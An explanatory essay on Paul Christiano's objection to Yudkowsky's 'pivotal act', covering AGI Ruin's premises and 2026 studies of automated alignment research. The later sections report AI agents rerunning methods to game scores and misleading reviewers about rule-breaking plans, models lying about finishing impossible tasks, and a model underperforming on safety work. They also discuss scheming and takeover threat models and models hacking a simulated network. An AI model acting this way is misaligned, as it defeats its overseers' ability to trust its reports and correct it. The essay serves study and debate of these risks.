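# Paul Christiano's objection to the "pivotal act" in AI safety strategy

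## What a pivotal act is and why Yudkowsky thought one was needed

In AI alignment, a pivotal act is a single action that decisively improves humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. Most people who use the term mean that a developer builds a very powerful AI, keeps it under control, and uses it to stop anyone else from building one that would kill everybody. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has spent much of his career warning that advanced AI could end humanity. On 5 June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 numbered points on why he expects that outcome on the current course, the sixth of which is that a pivotal act is needed.

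Two weeks later, on 19 June, Paul Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted much of the list but called the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because he thought many contributions could lower the risk without any one being decisive. Filan (2021) introduced him on a podcast as a learning theorist who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center, where he worked on ways to keep future AI systems in line with human interests.

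Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An aligned AI reliably does what its developers intend and does not try to take power from people. Yudkowsky sets a much lower bar. He would settle for a powerful AGI that carries out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to manage even that. The acute risk period is the time when some actor could build an AI that destroys or disempowers humanity. A passively safe system, such as a sponge (Yudkowsky's example), is harmless because it lacks the ability to do great damage, whatever its aims.

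### A guarded term

Yudkowsky defined "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a wiki for explaining technical ideas. Arbital's *Pivotal act* currently applies the term to "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". An action therefore counts only if it affects whether humanity has a long future.

He also calls it a "guarded" term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and shouldn't. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher proposes a paper on how self-driving trucks cause unemployment. The researcher can always find a connection, for example that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step is plausible, but countless other things also affect how friendly nations are toward each other, so the paper would change almost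 nothing. If "pivotal" covers such cases, Yudkowsky argues, funders end up paying for research that universities would have done anyway.

By contrast, Yudkowsky does count it as a pivotal act if an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. This doesn't save the world, since the copies might still fail to solve alignment. But it changes the contest, because the copies get about 27 years of working time for each day everyone else gets.

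Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between pivotal and merely desirable events with a deck of cards that contains a few aces. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability. Red aces turn out well for humanity, and black aces destroy it. Somebody keeps dealing until an ace comes up or a card appears that stops the deal. Most cards, such as a chess program or a voice assistant, make no difference to what follows. A card that changes the remaining deck so that 90% of the aces are red, up from 10%, is pivotal even though the game continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, because it leaves the game much the same.

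With eight billion people alive, the one percentage point of survival that the 51% card adds is worth 80 million lives in expectation, before counting anyone unborn. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this. He defends the sharp line as a stopgap that nobody would need if they could put solid numbers on what each project contributes. It is a rule for choosing what to work on, and it leaves open whether many 51% cards could together achieve as much as one pivotal card.

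The meaning of "pivotal" has also changed. Until late 2021 it covered any event that settled humanity's fate, and the old page's examples included an unaligned AI taking over the universe. This made the term awkward to use, because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it, so the question "how hard is a pivotal act?" had two very different answers. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, a colleague revised the page to restrict the term to good events. "Existential catastrophe" became the term for the bad events and "astronomically significant event" the term for both. The old page also listed a unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case, which is relevant because the dispute is partly about what governments can do.

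According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a later complaint about loose usage, the term began to circulate around 2020 and spread quickly when MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Most people picked it up from context, apparently without learning its definition, and some then applied it to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. In the discussion under that post, one defender of the concept allowed that a delay could qualify if somebody also had a plan for using the extra years to secure a lasting good outcome. The defenders want the acute risk period to end, so an act that only prolongs it is not enough.

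### From spreading capability to one large act

*AGI Ruin* argues across seven of its 43 points that such an act is necessary. Yudkowsky gave an earlier version of the argument in September 2021, in an online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that was part of the MIRI series.

The argument begins with proliferation (point 4). GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so ever weaker actors become able to build AGI. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can too. In his earlier exchange with Ngo, he had put the window at three months to two years in the best case, where only a very few actors have AGI and they choose not to scale it to a lethal level. He thinks that if all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress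 in both hardware and software stops across the whole Earth. A critic can dispute the length of the window or argue that governments could keep it open much longer than he supposes.

Point 5 is harder to dispute. Building a weak, harmless system is not enough, because somebody else will later build a stronger one. The sponge does no damage, but it would not stop Facebook AI Research, Yudkowsky's usual example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later.

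Yudkowsky therefore argues that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for something strong enough to "flip the gameboard" and keep everyone else from building a lethal system (point 6). He describes the requirement as aligning an AI that can do "some single very large thing". The two earlier points, if true, establish that something has to end the danger, but not that one system must end it in a single act. That is a further premise, which a critic can reject while accepting everything he says about proliferation and harmless sponges.

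Yudkowsky argues in point 7 that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning acts that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out and that would still stop every other project. If people could perform such an act themselves, they could do it today without waiting for AI. They can't, because the actors they would need to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. The AI must therefore contribute something that people were nowhere near working out, and an AI able to do that is no longer too weak to be dangerous. As an example of what fails, Yudkowsky describes letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thinks this would be "cool", but that the careless laboratory would still destroy the world just as soon.

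Point 11 supports the same conclusion with an argument about training. An AI can practise a safe task millions of times, cheaply and without its failures hurting anyone. But no one can afford a million failed attempts at nanotechnology, and no one could make a thousand failed attempts to destroy the world's GPUs, because people would notice. The AI therefore has to succeed at something very different from what it practised, and its good behaviour has to carry over too. A critic can question whether the task must be so different from the practice.

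Yudkowsky bases his claim that no weak pivotal act exists on general reasoning about power and on the failure of people who have looked for one. His conversation with Ngo includes some of these attempts. Ngo first proposed using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would be more dangerous than having an AI design nanomachines, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. They then discussed an AI that only proves mathematical theorems. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good deal easier to build safely, but remarked that a rock is also very safe and isn't enough to save the world. He said that if a machine-readable proof could save the world, he would drop everything else and pursue it, but he couldn't see any proof that would.

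Ngo's other two candidates were political. AI might help monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it might supply arguments and demonstrations of the danger strong enough to scare the world's main decision-makers into holding back progress. Yudkowsky replied that strict monitoring was infeasible, given how countries have behaved in the past, and that any feasible monitoring would be too weak to hold once the know-how spread. He added that AI would do little of the work, so people could already try it. He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain for aligning anything.

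Ngo had complained earlier that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default", but he agreed to work within it for the time being. He preferred to argue about how minds work and leave geopolitics to others. The political proposals therefore got one brief answer each. That is little testing for a premise meant to rule out every possible weak act, especially where the premise depends on how governments behave.

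Two more points describe what operating the strong system involves. Point 9 compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its operators maintain the design properties that prevent a meltdown. An AI performing a pivotal act is able to kill everyone, and only its correct design prevents it from doing so. It is hard to accept point 7 and reject point 9.

In point 30, Yudkowsky rules out an obvious safeguard, in which the AI writes a plan and people read it before anyone acts. If people cannot perform the act today, the plan must rely on something the AI knows and they don't, if only that this sequence of steps leads to the result they want. They therefore cannot trace all its consequences. An AI whose plans they could trace completely would be much weaker than they are in that field, and so useless for the purpose. This premise depends on the assumption that checking a plan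 takes roughly the same knowledge as inventing it, and a critic can reject that assumption while accepting the rest of the argument.

If every step holds, alignment is hard because developers have to align an AI strong enough that failure kills everyone, and they have to do it before the deadline and on the first attempt that matters. Yudkowsky uses the pivotal act to set the minimum strength of AI that anybody must learn to control, and so to answer the suggestion that humanity could stick to weak AI. If a lesser use of AI would be enough, alignment becomes correspondingly easier. He does not present failure as inevitable. When Ngo summarised him as holding that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", he objected to the word "will", saying that the techniques were not on course to be good enough but that people could still change course.

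### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". In the 2021 version, "melt all GPUs", self-replicating nanomachines spread through the open air and destroy the chips. He says that he does not advocate this and that it would be a poor choice for anyone who had a powerful AGI. The machines would have to find their targets in a very complicated open environment, which makes the task needlessly hard to align.

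Yudkowsky uses burning the GPUs as his example because every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can make in public and still get a hearing. If he named one he favoured, the conversation would turn to how he dared to suggest it. So he names one he can disown as "a mild overestimate" of the power needed to keep others from destroying the world within six months or three years. If it were not an overestimate, burning the GPUs would be the smallest act that suffices, and therefore the correct answer, and he could no longer disown it. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, easier to align and just as far outside the window, but did not name it.

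MIRI's policy was already to look for the smallest sufficient act. In the strategy notes to a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) hoped for AGI with "the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period". Some readers took this as permission to skimp on safety. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that developers should instead over-engineer the system for safety and also limit its capabilities to what the task requires, because each added capability must be aligned and could cause a failure.

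*AGI Ruin* also uses the GPU example to test alignment proposals. Yudkowsky suggests asking how any clever proposal would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many proposals fail immediately, either because the system they describe could not do anything so powerful or because, if it could, it would not be easy to align. But Yudkowsky does not disclose the act he has in mind, so readers have only his word that the GPU example mildly overestimates the power a pivotal act requires. If the true minimum is far lower, the test rejects proposals that would have been good enough.

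Critics have disputed some of these premises more than others. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point rereading that still treats the list as the most authoritative account of Yudkowsky's views, accepts point 5 outright, calls point 9 close to a truism, and disputes the other five. Christiano's objection to the pivotal act itself starts at point 6, where the argument moves from a danger that has to end to a single act that ends it.

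## Christiano's objection: risk can fall without one decisive act

Christiano shares most of Yudkowsky's alarm about AI. He begins *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* with nineteen points of agreement. He writes that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt "coup" that gives people little opportunity to resist. Once AI has a large impact, he expects it to make the world unrecognisable within years rather than decades, and he sees a real chance that this takes only months. In the comments, he put the chance of a singularity (runaway change driven by AI) at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

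Christiano is not counting on governments to prevent this either. A policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he thought humanity had about even odds of handling a new problem of this size well, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident.

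The objection is the fifth of his 27 disagreements. Christiano holds that the risk can fall greatly without any particular act being pivotal. Aligned AI can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy", his term for unexploited opportunities, such as insecure computers, that an unaligned AI could use to grow explosively. He spends only three sentences on this and says in the list's heading that he mostly states his disagreements without argument, so readers have to assemble the supporting case from other items on the list.

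### How partial measures add up

Hypothetical figures can illustrate his claim. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that some AI destroys or disempowers humanity. The chance of surviving ten years is then 0.9^10, or about 35%. Now suppose that people adopt up to three measures, each of which cuts the remaining yearly risk by 30%. The right-hand columns show the same calculation for a starting yearly risk of 90%.

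| Measures in place | Yearly risk, from 10% | Ten-year survival | Yearly risk, from 90% | Ten-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% | 90% | one in ten billion |
| One | 7% | 48% | 63% | 0.005% |
| Two | 4.9% | 61% | 44% | 0.3% |
| Three | 3.4% | 71% | 31% | 2.5% |

Starting from 10%, the three measures together double the chance of survival, although none of them is decisive. If any one fails, the other two still give a 61% chance of survival. Starting from 90%, the same measures improve the odds enormously, but humanity still almost certainly dies. The value of partial measures therefore depends heavily on how bad things are to begin with, and Yudkowsky thinks they are very bad.

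A low yearly risk is also not enough if it stays constant. At 3.4% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 3%. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risks over the whole future add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 3.4% and shrinks by a tenth every year, that chance is about 71%. Yudkowsky is right that the acute risk period has to end, but a steady decline in risk can end it without one decisive act.

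The table also assumes that the measures work independently of one another, which favors Christiano's argument because all three depend on the AI being aligned. If there is a 50% chance that the AI only appears aligned, and all three measures do nothing in that case, the chance of surviving ten years falls from 71% to 53%. An AI that was deceiving its developers could easily increase the risk.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI debated a critic of the pivotal act concept over whether small changes add up, in the discussion under the June 2022 post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. Bensinger's starting point resembles the right-hand side of the table. He wrote that AGI destroys the world by default, that various deliberate actions could stop it, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to an awesome future without any major event.

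The critic compared the problem to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence so that one failure doesn't spread. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down safely. The critic allowed that such heroics sometimes work, but said that most of a plant's safety comes from other measures. The critic also challenged readers to name a single pivotal event in the past three billion years. Bensinger found this challenge weak because AGI is new and behaves according to its own causes. He said that anyone who reasons from the fact that the situation is "complex" ignores nearly everything they know about it.

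The plant analogy is also weak because a plant has one operator, who can install every layer, while AI has many developers, and a careless one can leave out all the layers. Engineers also learned from plant accidents that left most of the world intact, which an AI accident might not. Layered defence describes well how one laboratory might make its own systems safe, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry, which was always about the other laboratories.

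The critic found Bensinger's claim ambiguous. It could mean that no gradual path to safety exists, which the critic thought highly implausible. It could also mean that humanity won't follow such a path without deliberate effort, which Christiano can accept because all his routes require somebody to do something. The critic hoped that "steering forces" would help, such as developers coming to want alignment because aligned systems perform better, but did not expect them to be enough. Another participant objected that many vague plans would fail even in combination. The critic agreed that it is worth asking where any given proposal reaches safety, but denied that small changes generally fail to add up.

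In a separate discussion that month, Bensinger estimated that if anything saves humanity, there is only a 2–5% chance that it will be a gradual process spread over many actors. His opponent put about 2–5% on acts planned as pivotal. Neither derived the figure from anything, so the numbers are evidence of little except how far apart the two were.

### What the objection assumes about AI

Partial measures help only if people have time to carry them out, so Christiano's objection depends on AI improving gradually (his disagreement 4). He reads Yudkowsky as saying that AI will improve itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment research. Christiano expects AI to improve itself by doing research and development much as people do, and to get better at this gradually, with no threshold at which it becomes "smart enough to improve itself".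 When a commenter pointed out that AI lacks fixed human limits such as brain size, he agreed that it would change much faster than people do. He estimated the speed from the rate at which people now improve AI, which suggested a timescale of months or years, most likely years.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who reviewed Christiano's list in December 2023, thinks that AI could become good at self-improvement early. Christiano had previously modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², where x is the level of capability. Its solution, x = 1/(T − t), rises smoothly but becomes infinite at time T. Kosoy proposes two curves of this kind, an ordinary one for AI that helps human researchers with tools and the like, and a steeper one, which starts lower, for AI designed to improve itself. When the steeper curve overtakes the ordinary one, capability remains continuous but its growth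 rate jumps. Suppose this happens when the ordinary curve has ten years left to run, and the steeper one grows ten times as fast from the same level. The time left then falls from ten years to one.

So "gradual" has to mean slow enough for people to respond. *Continuity Assumptions*, a post written shortly after *AGI Ruin*, argues that if capabilities grow continuously, some systems will fall between harmless and lethal, such as an AI that tries to deceive its developers but does it badly. Developers who test for deception throughout training could catch that system, learn from it and stop. In reply, a reader imagined an AI that progresses continuously from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours, which is too fast to help anyone. The reader expected people to squander even two years, but thought thirty years would be very different. Christiano's estimate of years, with a real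 chance of months, is uncomfortably close to the shorter of those periods.

In his disagreement 7, Christiano said in 2022 that he expected AI to speed up research fairly soon by generating ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes. It would help in small ways well before it could double the pace of AI research, and by the time it could double that pace, it could also greatly accelerate alignment research. Self-improvement would then leave less time for alignment research but also make that research faster. Christiano grants that this doesn't make the problem go away, since if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious that AIs will.

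Gradual progress doesn't by itself mean that AI will become useful before it becomes dangerous. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* distinguished the point at which an AI could kill everyone from the point at which people and their AI could perform a pivotal act, and read Yudkowsky as claiming that the first comes earlier even if progress is slow. If Yudkowsky is right, slower progress only lengthens the period in which AI can kill everyone but can't yet help enough. The assumption that useful AI comes first seems the hardest to settle by argument, because it depends on the order in which AI acquires abilities.

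Yudkowsky expects any AI capable of a pivotal act to be very good at manipulating people too. Christiano answers that developers will train AI mainly for research and give it tools and many collaborating copies for that purpose, so it will more likely become superhuman at research before manipulation. He adds that he holds part of this view only "very weakly". Kosoy objects that it may be much easier to specify a training objective for making AI more capable than for making it safe. A developer can measure whether a new model scores higher on a test, but has no comparable measure of whether it would behave well once it had real power. AI might then speed up both capabilities and alignment research and still leave alignment further behind.

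Christiano uses the same picture to answer Yudkowsky's point 11, about the leap from safe practice to a dangerous task. He expects early systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine these skills in large projects, at first alongside many people, so no single system has to make the leap. One commenter who agreed with most of Christiano's list thought this answer missed Yudkowsky's meaning. In the commenter's reading, Yudkowsky meant that an AI trained on weak tasks either stays too weak for the dangerous task or acquires a general intelligence that turns lethal when somebody gives it that task.

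Christiano's argument also depends on people being able to judge what the AI produces. Yudkowsky argued in his point 30 that they could not, because a plan worth having must draw on knowledge they lack. Christiano calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" (disagreement 19). He says that verifying something is much easier than generating it in virtually every field of research and development. For example, a mathematician can follow a proof that she would never have found.

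Yudkowsky, though, was thinking of a sequence of actions in the world, while Christiano's example is a contribution to alignment research. Researchers can test a new training method on small models before anyone depends on it, which they can't do with a pivotal act. If many modest contributions are enough, as Christiano argues in disagreement 5, people have easier things to check, which makes disagreement 19 more plausible.

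It still has limits, and Christiano lists some of them. A footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* gives ten difficulties discussed in a report by his organisation, the Alignment Research Center. In one, an AI tampers with the sensors that people rely on, in ways they could not recognise even after examining its proposed actions for a very long time. In another, harmful actions have no detectable consequences for many years. Kosoy doubts that dividing the work into small pieces would help. People can check a formal proof line by line, but to judge a long informal argument they may have to learn a new way of thinking about the subject, which they can't do by reading only a small piece of the argument.

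### Surviving without a plan

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that surviving worlds have a written, public plan by this stage, and had it decades earlier. Christiano replied in disagreement 26 that surviving worlds probably have no such plan, and that Yudkowsky lacks a clear picture of what successful plans look like. Ngo supported Christiano in the discussion, saying that the Wright brothers' approach to building an aeroplane worked even though it would not have counted as a plan by Yudkowsky's standards.

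Under questioning, Christiano conceded that the best possible worlds would have many very good plans and extensive analysis of how each might play out. He did not think anyone had a plan with an acceptably high chance of working that would also stand up to scrutiny, nor would he say there was a plan to hold back powerful AGI until researchers had fixed the known problems. He said many people hoped to establish enough agreement about the risk to delay deployment by six months to two years if things looked dangerous, and had some thoughts about harder moves that might delay it for longer. On the yearly-risk picture, the value of such a delay depends entirely on what people achieve during it.

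More generally, he thinks humanity can do without a master plan because alignment could succeed in many separate ways, and humanity needs only enough of them to work. Kosoy answers with an argument she credits to Yudkowsky. If a rocket's designers overlook something important, the rocket is far more likely to explode than to turn out unusually fuel-efficient. A good future is a similarly narrow target, so the things nobody has thought of should mostly lower the odds of reaching it. The Wright brothers could also crash a glider and try again, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that alignment has to be right on the first critical try. Unlike Yudkowsky, Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then.

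### How much of the dispute is about a word

Arbital counts its example of the fifty uploaded researchers as pivotal, which is awkward for both sides. The copies do only alignment research, and Christiano lists advancing alignment research first among the ways to reduce risk without a pivotal act.

Arbital's reason, which *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes at length, is that the copies would be the only ones in existence, rather than one more input into a large pool. Arbital says a machine that settles whether statements follow from the standard axioms of mathematics would not qualify, because it would help alignment only by advancing mathematics, and many other things also help alignment.

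This test gives strange results when several actors do the same thing. If five laboratories each ran fifty copies, none of the five sets might count as pivotal, although the world would have more alignment research than before. The same problem arises if the speed increases in stages. Going from normal speed to 10,000 times normal takes about fourteen doublings, each an equally modest improvement on the last, so picking one as the act would be arbitrary. If AI research assistants improve in this way, Christiano and Yudkowsky can agree about everything that happened while Christiano says that no act was pivotal and Yudkowsky says that the whole sequence was.

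Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the term means. Johannes C. Mayer, a defender of pivotal acts, objects in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023) that many people take the term to mean a dystopian scheme to "deploy AGI to take over the world". His own example has no "monolithic control structure". Christiano's objection has less force against a definition this broad, but anyone who adopts it also has less reason to use burning all the GPUs as the standard example.

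Under any definition of "pivotal", Christiano and Yudkowsky would still disagree about how powerful the AI must be and whether anyone can trust it. The fifty copies are human minds, so their colleagues have some idea of what they want, but making them first requires an AI able to copy a brain. Christiano hopes to get comparable research from a succession of weaker AIs, each capable enough to be useful but not yet lethal. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that using AI for alignment research would be more dangerous than having it design nanomachines.

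Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act". She thinks it carries too many assumptions and tends to lead to unproductive political arguments, so she suggests speaking of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. Such a system could take any form, and several institutions could build it over years. But she still requires the aligned AI to be capable enough to serve in it, so developers would have to align an AI strong enough to defend against whatever careless developers build.

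## Three ways aligned AI could lower the risk, and how they have fared

Of the three uses Christiano proposed for aligned AI, researchers have tested alignment research most directly. Each generation of AI helps people work out how to align the next, slightly stronger one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a programme in detail. Each round ends with an estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If that probability is low enough, the developers use the new system for the next round. The plan requires a first system that isn't scheming, and it works best if each step up in ability is small.

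### Alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this idea in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (going along with whatever the user believes) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and tried again. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model.

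On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved: (new score − old score) / (1 − old score). A method that raised a model from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, scored 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero overall.

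Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also helped on another benchmark that the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best solution had closed 65% of the gap, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is the closest the study came to having a weaker AI align a stronger one, but Opus 4.8 was barely stronger, scoring 158 against Sonnet 5's 156 on a general capability index. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the scores.

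The agents' advantage over people is smaller than it first appears. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours but no chance to test and revise their ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

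The agents' clearest advantage is scale, since an hour of an agent's work cost about $4, compared with $150 for an hour of a researcher's. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea.

Chen and colleagues' methods also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that a method could fail this check only if scores dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points.

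All of this depends on having a benchmark, and Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argue that the hardest parts of alignment have none. No one can safely test whether a very powerful AI would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance, so researchers have to test something else, such as honesty in conversation, and judge what the result implies. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "fuzzy" because they have no clear standard of success, and they worry most about those where human judgement is reliably wrong. If people train an AI by approving or rejecting its work, the mistakes they don't notice can survive even if the AI has no hidden goal.

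More evidence may not help either. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if there is also a 5% chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption that makes them miss the flaw, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 5%, and more tests of the same kind won't reduce it. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

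In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so events won't force them to solve it in time. He expects some of the highest-level questions to need careful reasoning, because experience won't settle them soon enough. He also complains that many alignment projects miss the key difficulties because researchers choose whatever is most tractable. An agent that works only on what a benchmark can measure has an extreme form of this problem.

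AI is much weaker at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 comparisons in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The paper estimates that other researchers would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models did about as well as guessing. Because there were so few comparisons, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance.

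The researchers' verdicts are not a very reliable standard. Before the discussions, estimated agreement among them was only 53%. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a different part of research judgement and got nearly the opposite result. The model was given a fixed problem, and it designed experiments and interpreted the results while a separate agent wrote the code. The study measured efficiency, so a model that matched an expert's score with half the computing time counted as twice as efficient. On eight tasks typical of AI development, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

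The two studies tested different models, so the contrast is not exact. But it fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose agents also did well once people had chosen the problem and how to score it. Broader work remains harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

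AI therefore helps with well-measured problems before it can judge open-ended ones. This supports Christiano's expectation that AI would contribute useful ideas early. But the tasks on which Opus 5.5 beat the experts came from ordinary AI development, which also supports Kosoy's worry that capabilities research will gain more than safety research because it is easier to score.

People still have to choose the safety problems and decide whether the answers add up to a safe system, and the agents produce a lot for them to read. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at the organisation Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes in dense jargon. Researchers who read the logs often came away with wrong impressions. This counts against Christiano's claim that checking research is much easier than producing it, at least for research of this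 kind. AI models may also be less willing to do safety research. GPT-6 Astra completed about 40% fewer tasks when the instructions framed them as safety research, according to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), a machine-written summary of an OpenAI report.

### Demonstrating the danger

Christiano also expects aligned AI to help show how dangerous unaligned AI is. People could use it to search other systems for harmful behaviour far more thoroughly than they could by hand, and take the results to whoever decides on releases or regulation. *Can we safely automate alignment research* lists evidence of danger among the things automated researchers could produce, so progress in automating research should also help provide that evidence.

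Chen and colleagues already used AI in this way on their own agents. Claude Opus 4.8 read the records of all 1,601 methods the agents had tried and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. Anthropic thinks the search caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

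Company tests found higher rates of cheating and lying in harder conditions. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These findings are useful to specialists, but a sceptic can fairly object that the tasks were artificial and nobody was hurt.

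AISI has produced a more dramatic demonstration. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether AI could find its own way into a simulated company network. The designers had considered likely threats, put the design through a security review and deliberately left no route for an attacker. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its last. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the runs don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do. A demonstration of the danger of unaligned AI would also need to show bad intent, and these runs showed only ability, since the models were carrying out the task AISI had set them.

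Christiano himself gives the strongest reason to doubt that such evidence will be enough. He thinks there probably won't be a strong consensus about catastrophic risk until AI already poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year. Even if there were a consensus, he sees a good chance that the world would respond in a "totally unproductive way". He also expects people to keep turning to risks that sound more realistic but are much less likely to end humanity.

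In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives. No argument had convinced him otherwise, and the proof came only when the bomb worked.

The success concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them, and that they could spread unchecked and cause mass extinction. Many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life were persuaded by this argument before anyone had built such an organism. They published a joint warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. But the people who understood the danger were also the ones who could stop, and they were driven largely by curiosity,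 whereas AI companies would have to give up products and a lead over their rivals to stop.

Alarm can also push people in the wrong direction, because showing that a model is dangerous usually also shows that it is powerful. A government alarmed by AISI's results might require stronger safeguards, or it might want the same model for its own hackers, which could easily raise the risk.

### Using up the free energy

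Christiano's third route is for aligned AI to use up the "free energy", meaning the opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise exploit. Suppose a program on millions of machines has a flaw, and an AI that finds it first can take over those machines. If developers use an aligned AI to find the flaw earlier, and the owners install the fix, the attack will fail. The defenders don't have to know who the attacker is or stop anyone from building an AI, which makes this very different from destroying the world's GPUs.

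Partial repairs help, but an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each. If defenders repair 99% of them, ten remain, and the attacker has a 65% chance of finding at least one. If they repair 99.9%, one remains, and the chance falls to 10%.

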